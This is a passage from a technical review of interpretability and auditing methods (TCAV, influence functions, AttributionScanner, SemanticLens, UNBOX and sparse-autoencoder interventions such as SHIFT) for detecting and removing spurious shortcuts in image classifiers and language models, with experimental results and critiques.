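where $h$ is the image's list of activations in that layer and $f_k(h)$ is the score for class $k$. A positive $S_k$ means that moving the activations slightly in the tag's direction would raise the score. The usual summary for a class is the share of its images for which $S_k$ is positive.

TCAV's first step is the same as training a probe, but the gradient also shows whether the output uses the direction the probe found. In the two-number layer $(d, r)$ for disease and race, the probe's weights were (0, 1). If the output weights are (1, 0), the gradient is also (1, 0) and $S_k$ is 0. If the output weights are (1, 0.5), $S_k$ is 0.5. $S_k$ differs between the two cases even though the probe is equally accurate in both.

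This depends on whether the vector represents the intended concept. If the tagged images also show smaller hands, the classifier may partly learn to recognise small hands, and TCAV will measure sensitivity to a mixture of the tag and hand size. Pasting the tag onto copies of the same images would avoid this.

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested the planted artefacts and six clinical concepts, including the finger joints, the wrist and the two bones of the forearm. They used 325 images per concept and trained each linear classifier 100 times to guard against chance results. A radiologist marked the clinical regions.

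TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not reliance on the blur. It also did not indicate that normal networks relied on the artefacts, so it seemed less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. This is probably because a heatmap can highlight a tag's sharp edges even if the network doesn't use the tag. TCAV can give a tag a value near zero even when the tag is easy to recognise from the activations, as long as moving the activations in the tag's direction doesn't change the class score.

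However, TCAV can test for the tag only if someone has already thought of it. With only the clinical concepts, the researchers found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks for any of the artefacts. Those results would not have given the engineer a reason to suspect a tag, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the results were the same.

ACE is meant to remove this requirement by cutting images into segments and using groups of similar segments as concepts. The researchers tried several ways of cutting up the images, but the tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples. The approach did not work for the stripes or the blur.

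They also tested influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected the network's performance on a given test image. For a test image with an artefact, the most influential training images contained the artefact more often if the network was faulty than if it was not. A validator who chose a tagged test image could therefore notice that these training images had tags too.

A common quality check for these rankings measures how many of the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image. A high share is supposed to be a good sign, but the faulty networks scored higher than the normal ones. This makes sense if a tag on every image of one class makes those images look alike to the network. A validator might be misled by the higher score into trusting a faulty network.

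### A trial with 200 people

Similarity scores don't show what people would conclude from an explanation, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or only the network's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

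The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew about possible artefacts rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2. The researchers conclude that the other explanations were not effective for people, even those who knew what kind of problem to look for.

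The ratings are somewhat more favourable to SmoothGrad than this conclusion suggests. Its users rated the faulty network one point below the normal one, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible artefacts. TCAV users did the same, but telling them about artefacts lowered their ratings of both networks, from 3 to 2 for the faulty one and from 4 to 3 for the normal one. The information may have made them more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the networks apart.

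Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. The result also comes from one task that most people can judge by eye, and many participants were not specialists who would validate a medical network. Still, a median of 3 means that many people who saw a faulty network's heatmaps did not reject it, and in practice such a network might go into use.

### Information that people can't see

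In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the three measures. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM for heatmaps and a statistical test for TCAV, so the measures can't show which type of explanation works better. The measures also lack a baseline score for a useless explanation.

To demonstrate the second problem, Cardozo and colleagues made artificial heatmaps for a simple task with a planted stripe. An ideal set marked the stripe whenever a faulty network would use it, and another set was random noise. The known-signal measure was 1.000 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.965 for the noise, and the other two measures were also nearly the same for both. This weakens the case based on similarity scores, since a high score may mean little.

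Their replacement, the explainer divergence score (EDS), is the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it is faulty. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks from different starting points. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 of each kind. A score of 0.5 is chance for every type of explanation.

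The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the classifiers often weren't good enough for this to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead. On the artificial heatmaps, EDS was 0.82 for the ideal set and 0.51 for the noise.

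They then tested real methods on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. The concept method was not TCAV, but one that extracts the values of chosen concepts from a network's activations. The overall scores were:

| Collection and artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
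|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above chance, and the heatmaps for 3dshapes were enough to identify faulty networks almost perfectly. Scores were 0.98 to 1.00 even for images that didn't contain the artefact and belonged to a different class. Yet Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a fault in these heatmaps. Similarly, a probe could predict race from embeddings whose plots showed no pattern.

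This is a useful finding, but it doesn't show that a validator could detect an unknown artefact. The classifier needed heatmaps from 70 networks that the researchers knew were faulty, all with the same artefact. A validator who could train such networks would already know what to look for. It would be more relevant to train the classifier on networks that rely on a square and test it on networks that rely on a different artefact.

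The classifier's success also doesn't show which feature is at fault. Networks that can use an easy artefact may learn differently in general, which could slightly change all their heatmaps. The images were much simpler than X-rays or photographs, and the large differences between the two collections suggest that the scores wouldn't transfer directly to real data.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) are also more optimistic. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, they found that SHAP and Attri-Net performed best of the methods they compared and could reliably identify faulty models. Attri-Net is a network designed to be interpretable, so it doesn't help a validator who receives a finished network of another kind. SHAP can be applied to such a network, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test it. It may have an advantage because it doesn't rely on gradients. Sun and colleagues' result is therefore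 compatible with poor results for the gradient methods.

### Tracing a prediction back to training images

A heatmap of a test image can't mark an artefact that isn't in that image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) look for the artefact in the training data instead. Their method finds the training images that most affected a prediction and makes heatmaps of those.

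To measure how much a training image matters, they use the network's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. They calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$, once for the training image and once for the test image, and compare the directions of the two gradients:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big).$$

A small training step that reduces the loss on the training image should also reduce the loss on the test image if $S$ is positive, and increase it if $S$ is negative. The heatmap is the gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels, smoothed with SmoothGrad. It shows where a small change to the training image would most affect its influence on the test image.

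Bacha and George illustrate the idea with a linear model that learns to add two numbers. In every training example but one, the second number is zero. If the exception is (0, 2), with the answer 2, and training includes a small penalty on large weights, the model might predict 4 for the test input (0, 5). Ranking the training examples would trace this prediction to the exception, and their method would trace it further, to the exception's second number.

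They then added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. Without the square, the network often classified sheep as cows. For one misclassified sheep, the Grad-CAM heatmap mainly marked the animal, which did not reveal the cause. The most influential training photographs showed sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps marked the square.

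One experiment tested the heatmaps on 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. For each pair, it kept the 20% of the training image's pixels that the heatmap ranked highest, replaced the others with average values, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.08 on average. When a random 20% of the pixels were kept instead, the loss rose by 0.08. The heatmaps therefore contain information about which parts of a training image affect a prediction.

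There is less evidence that the method finds shortcuts. The sheep experiment is a single example. In a larger test, the researchers put a coloured patch on a varying share of the training images of dogs, then added the patch to test images of ships. As the share rose, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and the heatmaps of the training images marked the patch more strongly. But these test images contained the patch, so the experiment did not measure how well the method works when the artefact is absent.

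A bright patch might also stand out in the heatmaps of a network that doesn't rely on it. Bacha and George could test this by training a network with the patch equally common in every class, as Clark and colleagues did with their watermark. The method also needs the training images, which an outside validator may not have.

### Grad-CAM on images without the marker

A small experiment in a textbook gave a different result for Grad-CAM. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a network to distinguish cats from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs, with 300 training images per class. Every training image of a car had a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. A control network trained on the same task without markers. (According to the preface, an AI model wrote most of the book, so the experiment deserves some caution until someone repeats it.)

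Birchfield recorded how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell within the marker's 25 pixels:

| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Without marker | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Control | With marker | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with marker | With marker | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with marker | Without marker | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

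The control network's heatmaps never peaked at the marker, even though a white square in a corner is conspicuous. This looks much better than the results of the tests by Adebayo and colleagues and the watermark retest, which both produced false alarms, but the measures differ. A heatmap can give the marker more importance than an average part of the image without peaking there. Counting peaks misses these milder false alarms, and may also miss an artefact that a network uses together with stronger features.

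The last row is more surprising, because Grad-CAM's heatmaps peaked in the marker's usual corner in 92% of the images even when the marker was absent. In the sheep experiment, Grad-CAM had mainly marked the animal. Birchfield suggests that Grad-CAM does better than plain gradients here because averaging the gradients over each feature map removes noise from individual pixels. This could explain why its peaks are more consistent, but not why they fall in an empty corner. The corner can be bright in a Grad-CAM heatmap only if some feature maps are active there. The network may have learned to respond to the marker's absence, or to the blank border that convolutional networks often add around an image.

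The two experiments also used different networks and artefacts, and the sheep result comes from one photograph. A validator could easily dismiss a bright corner in a single heatmap, but would have good reason to check that corner in the training data if the heatmaps peaked in the same empty corner in 92% of the images.

Birchfield concludes that accuracy can't reveal a shortcut but that these visualisations can, if the user knows to check. In the experiment, though, the clearest evidence that the network relied on the marker is that its accuracy fell from 98% to 63% when the marker was missing. The heatmaps would be most useful to someone who didn't yet know which part of the image to change.

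## Two tools for auditing a whole image model

A recurring pattern such as Birchfield's bright empty corner is easier to find with a tool that sorts a whole dataset into groups. SpRAy groups heatmaps. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for model validation that groups the images themselves, helps the user label the groups, and then retrains the network.

Many earlier tools use records about each image, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner, to find groups of images on which the model does badly. These records are expensive to collect, and they won't include a tag that nobody has noticed. AttributionScanner needs only the labelled images and the network.

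### Grouping images by what the heatmap marks

The system works with convolutional networks. For each image, it takes the list of activations $F_{ij}$ at every position of a convolutional layer and a Grad-CAM heatmap of the same size, scaled so that its values $W_{ij}$ add up to 1. It then averages the activations, using the heatmap as weights:

$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} F_{ij}.$$

Suppose a scan has two positions, the lungs with activations (5, 0) and the printed tag with activations (0, 5). Their plain average is (2.5, 2.5). If the heatmap gives the tag a weight of 0.9 and the lungs 0.1, the weighted average is (0.5, 4.5), which puts the scan close to other scans whose heatmaps mark a tag, even if the lungs look different. Unlike SpRAy, the average ignores position, so a tag in the left corner and one in the right corner would give the same result.

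Next, UMAP lays the weighted averages out as points on a plane, and the k-means algorithm divides the points into groups around a chosen number of centres. The system raises that number until the images in each group have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the group's centre. This similarity check uses the full lists of activations, so it gives some protection against groups that exist only in the UMAP plot.

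The system then produces a synthetic picture of what the members of each group share, much as the activation atlas does for each grid cell. The pictures fill the outlines of the groups in the plot and form a mosaic. The user can click on a piece to see the group's images and heatmaps, and label the group "core" if the network uses the right feature or "spurious" if it doesn't. The system uses these labels to estimate how likely every other group is to be spurious, on the assumption that nearby groups in the plot are alike.

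That assumption is risky because distances between clusters in a UMAP plot can mislead. Xuan and colleagues also point out that the assumption may fail for a network with many classes, where two groups can lie far apart even though the network uses proper features in both. The user can overrule the estimates.

To test whether weighting activations by the heatmap helps, the researchers compared the heatmaps of each image's ten nearest neighbours in the plot. The heatmaps were much more alike with weighted activations than with unweighted ones, which is nearly guaranteed because the weights come from the heatmaps. The neighbours' content was about equally similar either way. The researchers did not run a rival tool on the same networks. They argue that Domino, which uses a vision-language model to describe groups of images, can go wrong in specialised fields that its model has learned little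 about. This is plausible for X-rays, but their own case studies used faces and birds, which such a model should handle well.

### Grey hair and water birds

Ten machine-learning experts who had never seen the system before used it to examine two networks. The first classified photographs of celebrities by whether they had grey hair and was 98.0% accurate. In two of its 50 groups, both the synthetic pictures and the heatmaps showed grey hair. In some other groups the network was usually right, but the heatmaps marked the mouth or eyes. In a group with only 72.4% accuracy, the heatmaps marked the background.

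The experts also found a group in which many of the network's apparent errors were labeling errors, where the dataset listed people as grey-haired when they weren't. A low score with a sensible heatmap hints at this problem, which a validator looking only for shortcuts might miss.

The second network distinguished waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. The network was 85.7% accurate. In the group where it was least accurate, the heatmaps highlighted the water. In another low-accuracy group, where the network mistook many waterbirds for landbirds, they highlighted the land. In two other groups, the heatmaps highlighted the birds.

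The experts compared the images to find out why. In the group with land backgrounds, the backgrounds looked alike and the birds varied a lot. In one of the good groups, the birds looked alike. The experts concluded that a strong, consistent bird pattern can outweigh the background. Pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds would have tested this directly, and this dataset makes that unusually easy. The experts also knew beforehand that the network probably relied on backgrounds, although they tried to work as if they didn't. The case is therefore better evidence that the tool can display a known shortcut than that it can reveal an unknown one.

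To correct the networks, the researchers added random noise to the regions that the heatmaps marked in spurious groups, and trained again. They did this once for the groups that the experts had labelled and once using the system's own estimates as well. They then measured accuracy on ordinary images, on images with noise over the spurious regions, and on images with noise over the regions that should matter:

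| Network | Ordinary images | Noise on spurious regions | Noise on proper regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair, original | 98.0% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Hair, retrained on experts' labels | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Hair, retrained on estimates | 98.1% | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| Birds, original | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Birds, retrained on experts' labels | 89.6% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Birds, retrained on estimates | 90.4% | 87.4% | 77.9% |

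After retraining, noise on the proper regions did more harm and noise on the spurious regions did less, as hoped. Some of this change was to be expected, because the networks were retrained on images with noise in spurious regions. The gain of almost five percentage points on ordinary bird photographs is more convincing.

Xuan and colleagues also combine the last two columns into a score that is positive when a network depends more on the proper regions. They report 0.068 for the original hair network, but the score calculated from its accuracies is about −0.079, so it depended slightly more on the spurious regions. However, neither kind of noise affected this network much. Its heatmaps marked mouths and backgrounds in several groups, but noise on such regions lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.8 points.

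Eight of the ten experts strongly agreed that the system helped them validate models, and all ten said they were confident in what they had found. They were less sure that the synthetic pictures were enough to understand a group without the other views, and two were neutral or somewhat disagreed. The study measured the experts' satisfaction but not whether they were right. Unlike the trial by Adebayo and colleagues, it included no normal network, so we don't know how often AttributionScanner's users would have reported a shortcut that wasn't there.

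### Searching a network by words

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) group the network's components (usually single units or feature maps) instead of the images. Their tool relies on a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP's image network and text network are trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore score how well any image matches any phrase.

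SemanticLens processes each component in three steps:

1. It finds the images that activate the component most, typically 30, and crops each to the part that matters for that component.
2. It runs the crops through CLIP and averages their embeddings, which gives the component a position in CLIP's space.
3. It uses an extension of LRP to calculate how much the component contributed to the network's predictions.

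A validator can then type a phrase and get the components that match it best. If $\vartheta$ is the component's embedding, $t$ the phrase's and $t_0$ that of an empty phrase, the match is

$$a = \cos(\vartheta, t) - \cos(\vartheta, t_0).$$

The subtraction matters because any piece of text has some similarity to any image. If a component has a similarity of 0.28 to "ruler" and 0.23 to the empty phrase, its match is only 0.05. The researchers searched an ImageNet network for "watermark" and found components that respond to watermarks and other text laid over photographs. Earlier researchers had found such components more or less by chance.

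Instead of searching, a validator can plot all the components with UMAP, so that each point is a component rather than an image. When Dreyer and colleagues did this for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, one small cluster labeled "chinese text" lay apart from the rest. Chinese characters are a known spurious feature of ImageNet. However, "chinese text" was already on the tool's preset list of labels. Without it, the cluster might have had a vaguer label from the list, such as "lettering texture". The plot also shows only that some components respond to Chinese characters. Dreyer and colleagues did not add characters to photographs to see which of the model's answers changed.

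They went further with the class "ox" in a better-trained version of the same network. They wrote one list of valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and another of spurious ones, then checked which list each important component matched. Some components had matched nothing in an earlier search, and inspection showed that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. These often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen, many of which show farmers at work.

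To see whether this affected the output, they generated pictures of the surroundings without asking for an ox, and measured how well the network's "ox" score separated them from real photographs of oxen. With one feature, such as palm trees, the AUROC was above 0.98. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. The generator might occasionally have drawn an ox beside the cart. But before the test, SemanticLens had found no important component for palm trees in a second network, VGG-16, and that network responded much less when palm trees replaced savanna in the picture.

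### Rulers, plasters and red skin

The researchers then audited a VGG-16 network trained on a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Because ordinary CLIP models encode little about skin lesions, they used one trained on such images. They based the valid concepts mostly on the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to check a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution.

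Several components matched medical criteria, including a blue-white veil over the lesion and irregular streaks for melanoma, and a regular border for harmless lesions. Others responded to artefacts, one to the scale bar of a ruler, another to blue plasters and a third to reddened skin. The network treated plasters and red skin as strong evidence for "other", and used the ruler slightly more for melanoma. None of the melanoma images available for testing showed a plaster or red skin, so an ordinary test could not have shown whether the network would miss a melanoma next to a plaster.

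Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they switched off the 40 of the 512 components in the penultimate layer that had artefact labels. In the second, they removed training images with artefacts, pasted artificial artefacts onto random images and retrained the network. Both slightly raised accuracy on test images without artefacts, and melanoma accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

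The two corrections differed much more when the researchers added artefacts to clean test images, either rulers and plasters cut from real photographs or a red tint over the whole image. Retraining greatly reduced the artefacts' effect on accuracy, though this is partly expected because the network had trained on similar edits. Switching off the 40 components barely helped, and the red tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%.

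The network must therefore have been able to detect the artefacts through components without an artefact label. Race was similarly spread over many activations in the chest X-ray networks. A validator who had stopped at the list of 40 components and the better accuracy on clean images would have thought the problem was solved.

The result for the red tint is also odd. The tint made the network less accurate on non-melanoma images, but it should have made it more accurate if the network treats red skin as evidence for "other". The tint also covered the lesion, so it may have changed the colours that the network uses to recognise melanoma. If so, the test measured something other than reliance on red skin, and is weaker evidence about the component that SemanticLens found.

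### Images or components

AttributionScanner examines groups of images. Because the network's accuracy can be measured on each group, the tool can show where the network fails and how many images are involved. SemanticLens examines the network's components, which have no accuracy of their own, and can show which classes depend on a component and which training images activate it most.

The choice also affects which shortcuts a validator is likely to find. If only 20 of the invented hospital's 1,000 scans had a tag, they could easily go unnoticed in a larger group of images, whereas a component that responded only to tags would have all 20 among its top 30 images. But if the network recognised the tag through small contributions from many components, there might be no tagged scans among any component's top images. AttributionScanner would then be more likely to find the shortcut, provided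 its heatmap is right, because the heatmap combines the contributions of all the feature maps in the layer.

Dreyer and colleagues describe SemanticLens as "operating without human input". This is true of the embedding step, but in the audits people wrote the lists of valid and spurious concepts and examined the components that matched neither. Deciding which concepts are spurious also takes judgment. Snow isn't part of a shovel, but it might reasonably appear near one. AttributionScanner needs no list, but the user has to look at each suspicious group, name what its heatmaps have in common and judge whether the network should use that feature.

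Using a vision-language model introduces errors of its own. To measure them, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 pictures for each label and checked how strongly a component responded to its own label compared with the others. A score of 1 means that no other label got a stronger response, and 0 means that no other label got a weaker one. For one ImageNet network, the average score was 0.75 when the labels were ImageNet's class names, but 0.45 with a list of 1,344 labels that included colours, textures and parts of objects. Random labels scored below 0.1. The labels are therefore informative, but they are least reliable for details such as colours and textures, and spurious features are often details of this kind. The average score also depended on the version of CLIP, ranging from 0.49 to 0.54 across three versions. The researchers did not run this test on the skin-cancer network.

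CLIP also groups things by meaning, which may not be how the network uses them. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped fish may be close together in CLIP's space but play different roles in a network that has to tell the animals apart. One component can also have several roles. The paper describes component 179 in the ImageNet network as a detector of both long-furred animals on grass and Indian people. This may be a slip, or the component may respond to both, in which case a single label would omit one of them.

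### Auditing a model from outside

Many validators can't use either tool, because the developer lets them submit images and see the resulting probabilities but doesn't give them the network. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) looks for spurious features under these conditions. An image generator makes a picture from a short description, such as "a picture of a bird", and the classifier gives the picture a probability for the class under study. A language model then suggests how to change the description, depending on whether the probability has risen or fallen, and a second call to the model rewrites it. This repeats up to 1,000 times. The method also generates pictures from single words in the best descriptions and keeps the words whose pictures get the highest probabilities.

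For a network trained on Waterbirds, the method found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. For ImageNet networks, pictures of water and sea animals raised the probability of "snorkel", and pictures of people typing raised the probability of "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. The space bar result agrees with what Kang and colleagues found by removing tokens.

This evidence is in one respect more direct than a heatmap or a labelled component, because it consists of changes in the output. But rewriting a description changes the whole image, so the method doesn't isolate one feature the way erasing a watermark does. Carnemolla and colleagues also used Grad-CAM heatmaps to interpret their ImageNet examples, which a validator without access to the network could not do.

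They compared UNBOX with tools that have more access by using each tool's findings to sort the training images into groups and then training a new network to do well on every group. These are some of the accuracies for the worst group, such as waterbirds on land:

| How the groups were found | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| UNBOX, from output probabilities | 88.6% | 90.0% |
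| DEXTER, from the network's weights | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| B2T, from the images | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Recorded groups | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Access to the weights added only one or two percentage points. But this comparison favours UNBOX, because the spurious features in these datasets are well known and easy to name, and the background fills much of each bird picture. Sorting and retraining also required the training images, so a validator with only output probabilities could have found the words but not corrected the model.

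Access to the network saves a lot of computation. Each step of UNBOX takes about 15 seconds on two powerful processors, so 1,000 steps for one class take just over four hours. At that rate, ImageNet's 1,000 classes could take nearly six months, although the search often stops early. SemanticLens can reuse the same embedded components for every class.

Access to the model's internals also helps with features that are hard to describe. UNBOX failed on "howler monkey", where the classifier seemed to use subtle textures and shapes among dense leaves, and changing the words hardly affected the probability. The noise pattern of a particular scanner would be even harder to describe. SemanticLens might not find a name for a component that responded to this pattern either, but it would list the component as important and unexplained, and the validator could look up which scanner had produced the images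 that activated it most.

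## Language models: finding spurious features inside the network and switching them off

Information about rulers and plasters was apparently spread over many components of the skin-cancer network. Single units are also hard to interpret in language models, so researchers often look instead for directions in a layer, such as TCAV's concept vector. A direction assigns a weight to each of the layer's activations, and the weighted sum measures how strongly an input has the property that the direction represents.

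A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each token in every layer. A heatmap can score each token's importance to an output, but it can't show which property of the token matters. If it highlights "actress" in a biography, the model may be using the person's profession or her gender. The heatmaps of the optic disc had the same limitation. In later layers, attention has also mixed information between tokens, as in vision transformers, so a token's position is even less reliable for locating the evidence the model used.

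### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer

A linear probe finds a direction for a property that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activations, finds directions without labels, and people name them afterwards. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain the hypothesis behind it. A layer can represent more properties than it has activations if each property has its own direction and only a few are present at a time. The autoencoder therefore rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions:

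$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $z_j$ is its strength in this input, which is never negative and usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers call the directions features or latents, and the second name avoids confusion with features of the input. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of latents, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

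Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values (3, 4) for some token. The autoencoder could combine a latent for nursing, with direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and a latent for female pronouns, with direction (0, 1) and strength 4. Or it could use a single latent for schools, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. Both options reconstruct the activations exactly, but their strengths add up to 7 and 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single latent.

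This preference can also combine a spurious feature with a legitimate one. If nursing and female pronouns nearly always appeared together in the training text, the penalty would favour merging them into one latent, and switching off gender would then switch off nursing too.

Real autoencoders are much larger. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of activations. Depending on the settings, 80 to 320 latents were active at a time. To label a latent, a person or another language model reads the passages in which the latent is most active.

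### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could use such latents to find and remove a shortcut. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. As with the COVID-19 detectors, no training example could show which property the classifier was using.

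The researchers tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession in 61.9% of cases and the person's gender in 87.4%. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, which is all an ordinary test set would have shown, but only about a quarter of the time for female professors and male nurses.

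Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's performance on the training data.
2. Inspect the most influential latents and decide which ones have nothing to do with the task.
3. Switch those off by setting their strengths to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still off.

Testing every latent separately in the first step would take too long, so the researchers approximated its effect with gradients. If $m$ is the classifier's loss and $a$ the latent's strength, the simplest estimate of the effect of switching it off is

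$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0-a).$$

If a latent has a strength of 4 and a gradient of −0.5, switching it off would raise the loss by an estimated 2, so the classifier would do worse. The estimate can be wrong if the gradient changes as the strength falls to zero, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten steps, much as integrated gradients does for pixels.

They found 67 influential latents. To interpret each one, they read passages from a general collection of text in which it was active, and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including latents that promoted words associated with women. The results on the balanced set were:

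| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 units chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

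The concept bottleneck is a classifier that receives only a text's similarity to a list of chosen concepts. For two other rows, the researchers used the balanced data to choose the units or latents that contributed most to recognising gender, which gave those methods an unfair advantage. Even so, switching off the units worked much worse than SHIFT, and switching off the latents worked no better than switching off those chosen by people.

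After retraining on the biased data, agreement with gender stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that little usable information about gender remained, since retraining could otherwise easily have brought the shortcut back. In a later version of the experiment, the researchers also switched off the same number of randomly chosen latents, which left the accuracy for profession almost unchanged at 61.8%.

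### Labels and interventions

A latent's label is evidence only about what the layer encodes, and it may be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified references to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although it had been automatically labelled as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

Switching a latent off directly tests whether the classifier relies on it. Even if Marks and colleagues had mislabelled some of their 55 latents, the effect of switching them off would still have been real, and the balanced set would still have shown whether the classifier's answers depended less on gender. Zero is also a fairly natural value for a latent, since most latents are zero for most inputs. A grey square or a black mask is much less natural in an ordinary photograph.

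Switching off latents could miss a shortcut in the 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations that the autoencoders failed to account for. It may also remove useful information that shares a latent's direction. This may have happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B and switched off 43 of 46 latents. Accuracy for profession rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and the model needed retraining to reach 95.0%.

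The experiment also doesn't show how well SHIFT finds an unexpected shortcut. The researchers judged the latents themselves and knew that gender was the problem. A validator who didn't suspect gender might have found it harder to dismiss some of the 55 latents as irrelevant, and would have had no balanced set to check the decision.

### Deleting the gendered words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this dataset is too easy to show the value of autoencoders. Ten of the 55 latents came from the start of the model, where a token's activations depend only on the token and not on its context. Switching off just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, with 72.3% for the worst group, while switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from latents that could do little more than recognise particular words.

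An even simpler method, tested next in the post, is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train on what remains. Accuracy was 93.7% and worst-group accuracy was 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. However, this classifier used an earlier layer than the original experiment did. On the original layer, deleting words gave only 86.5%.

Deleting words requires someone to know in advance that gender is the shortcut and which words reveal it. SHIFT could in principle expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, or one that doesn't depend on particular words, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

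In a related 2026 experiment, *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller switched off selected latents in the larger model Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's stereotypes linking race and gender to professions without making it worse at recognising the demographic associations of names. The model could apparently stop using a demographic characteristic in one kind of judgment while still encoding it.

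### Autoencoders and simple probes on unfamiliar data

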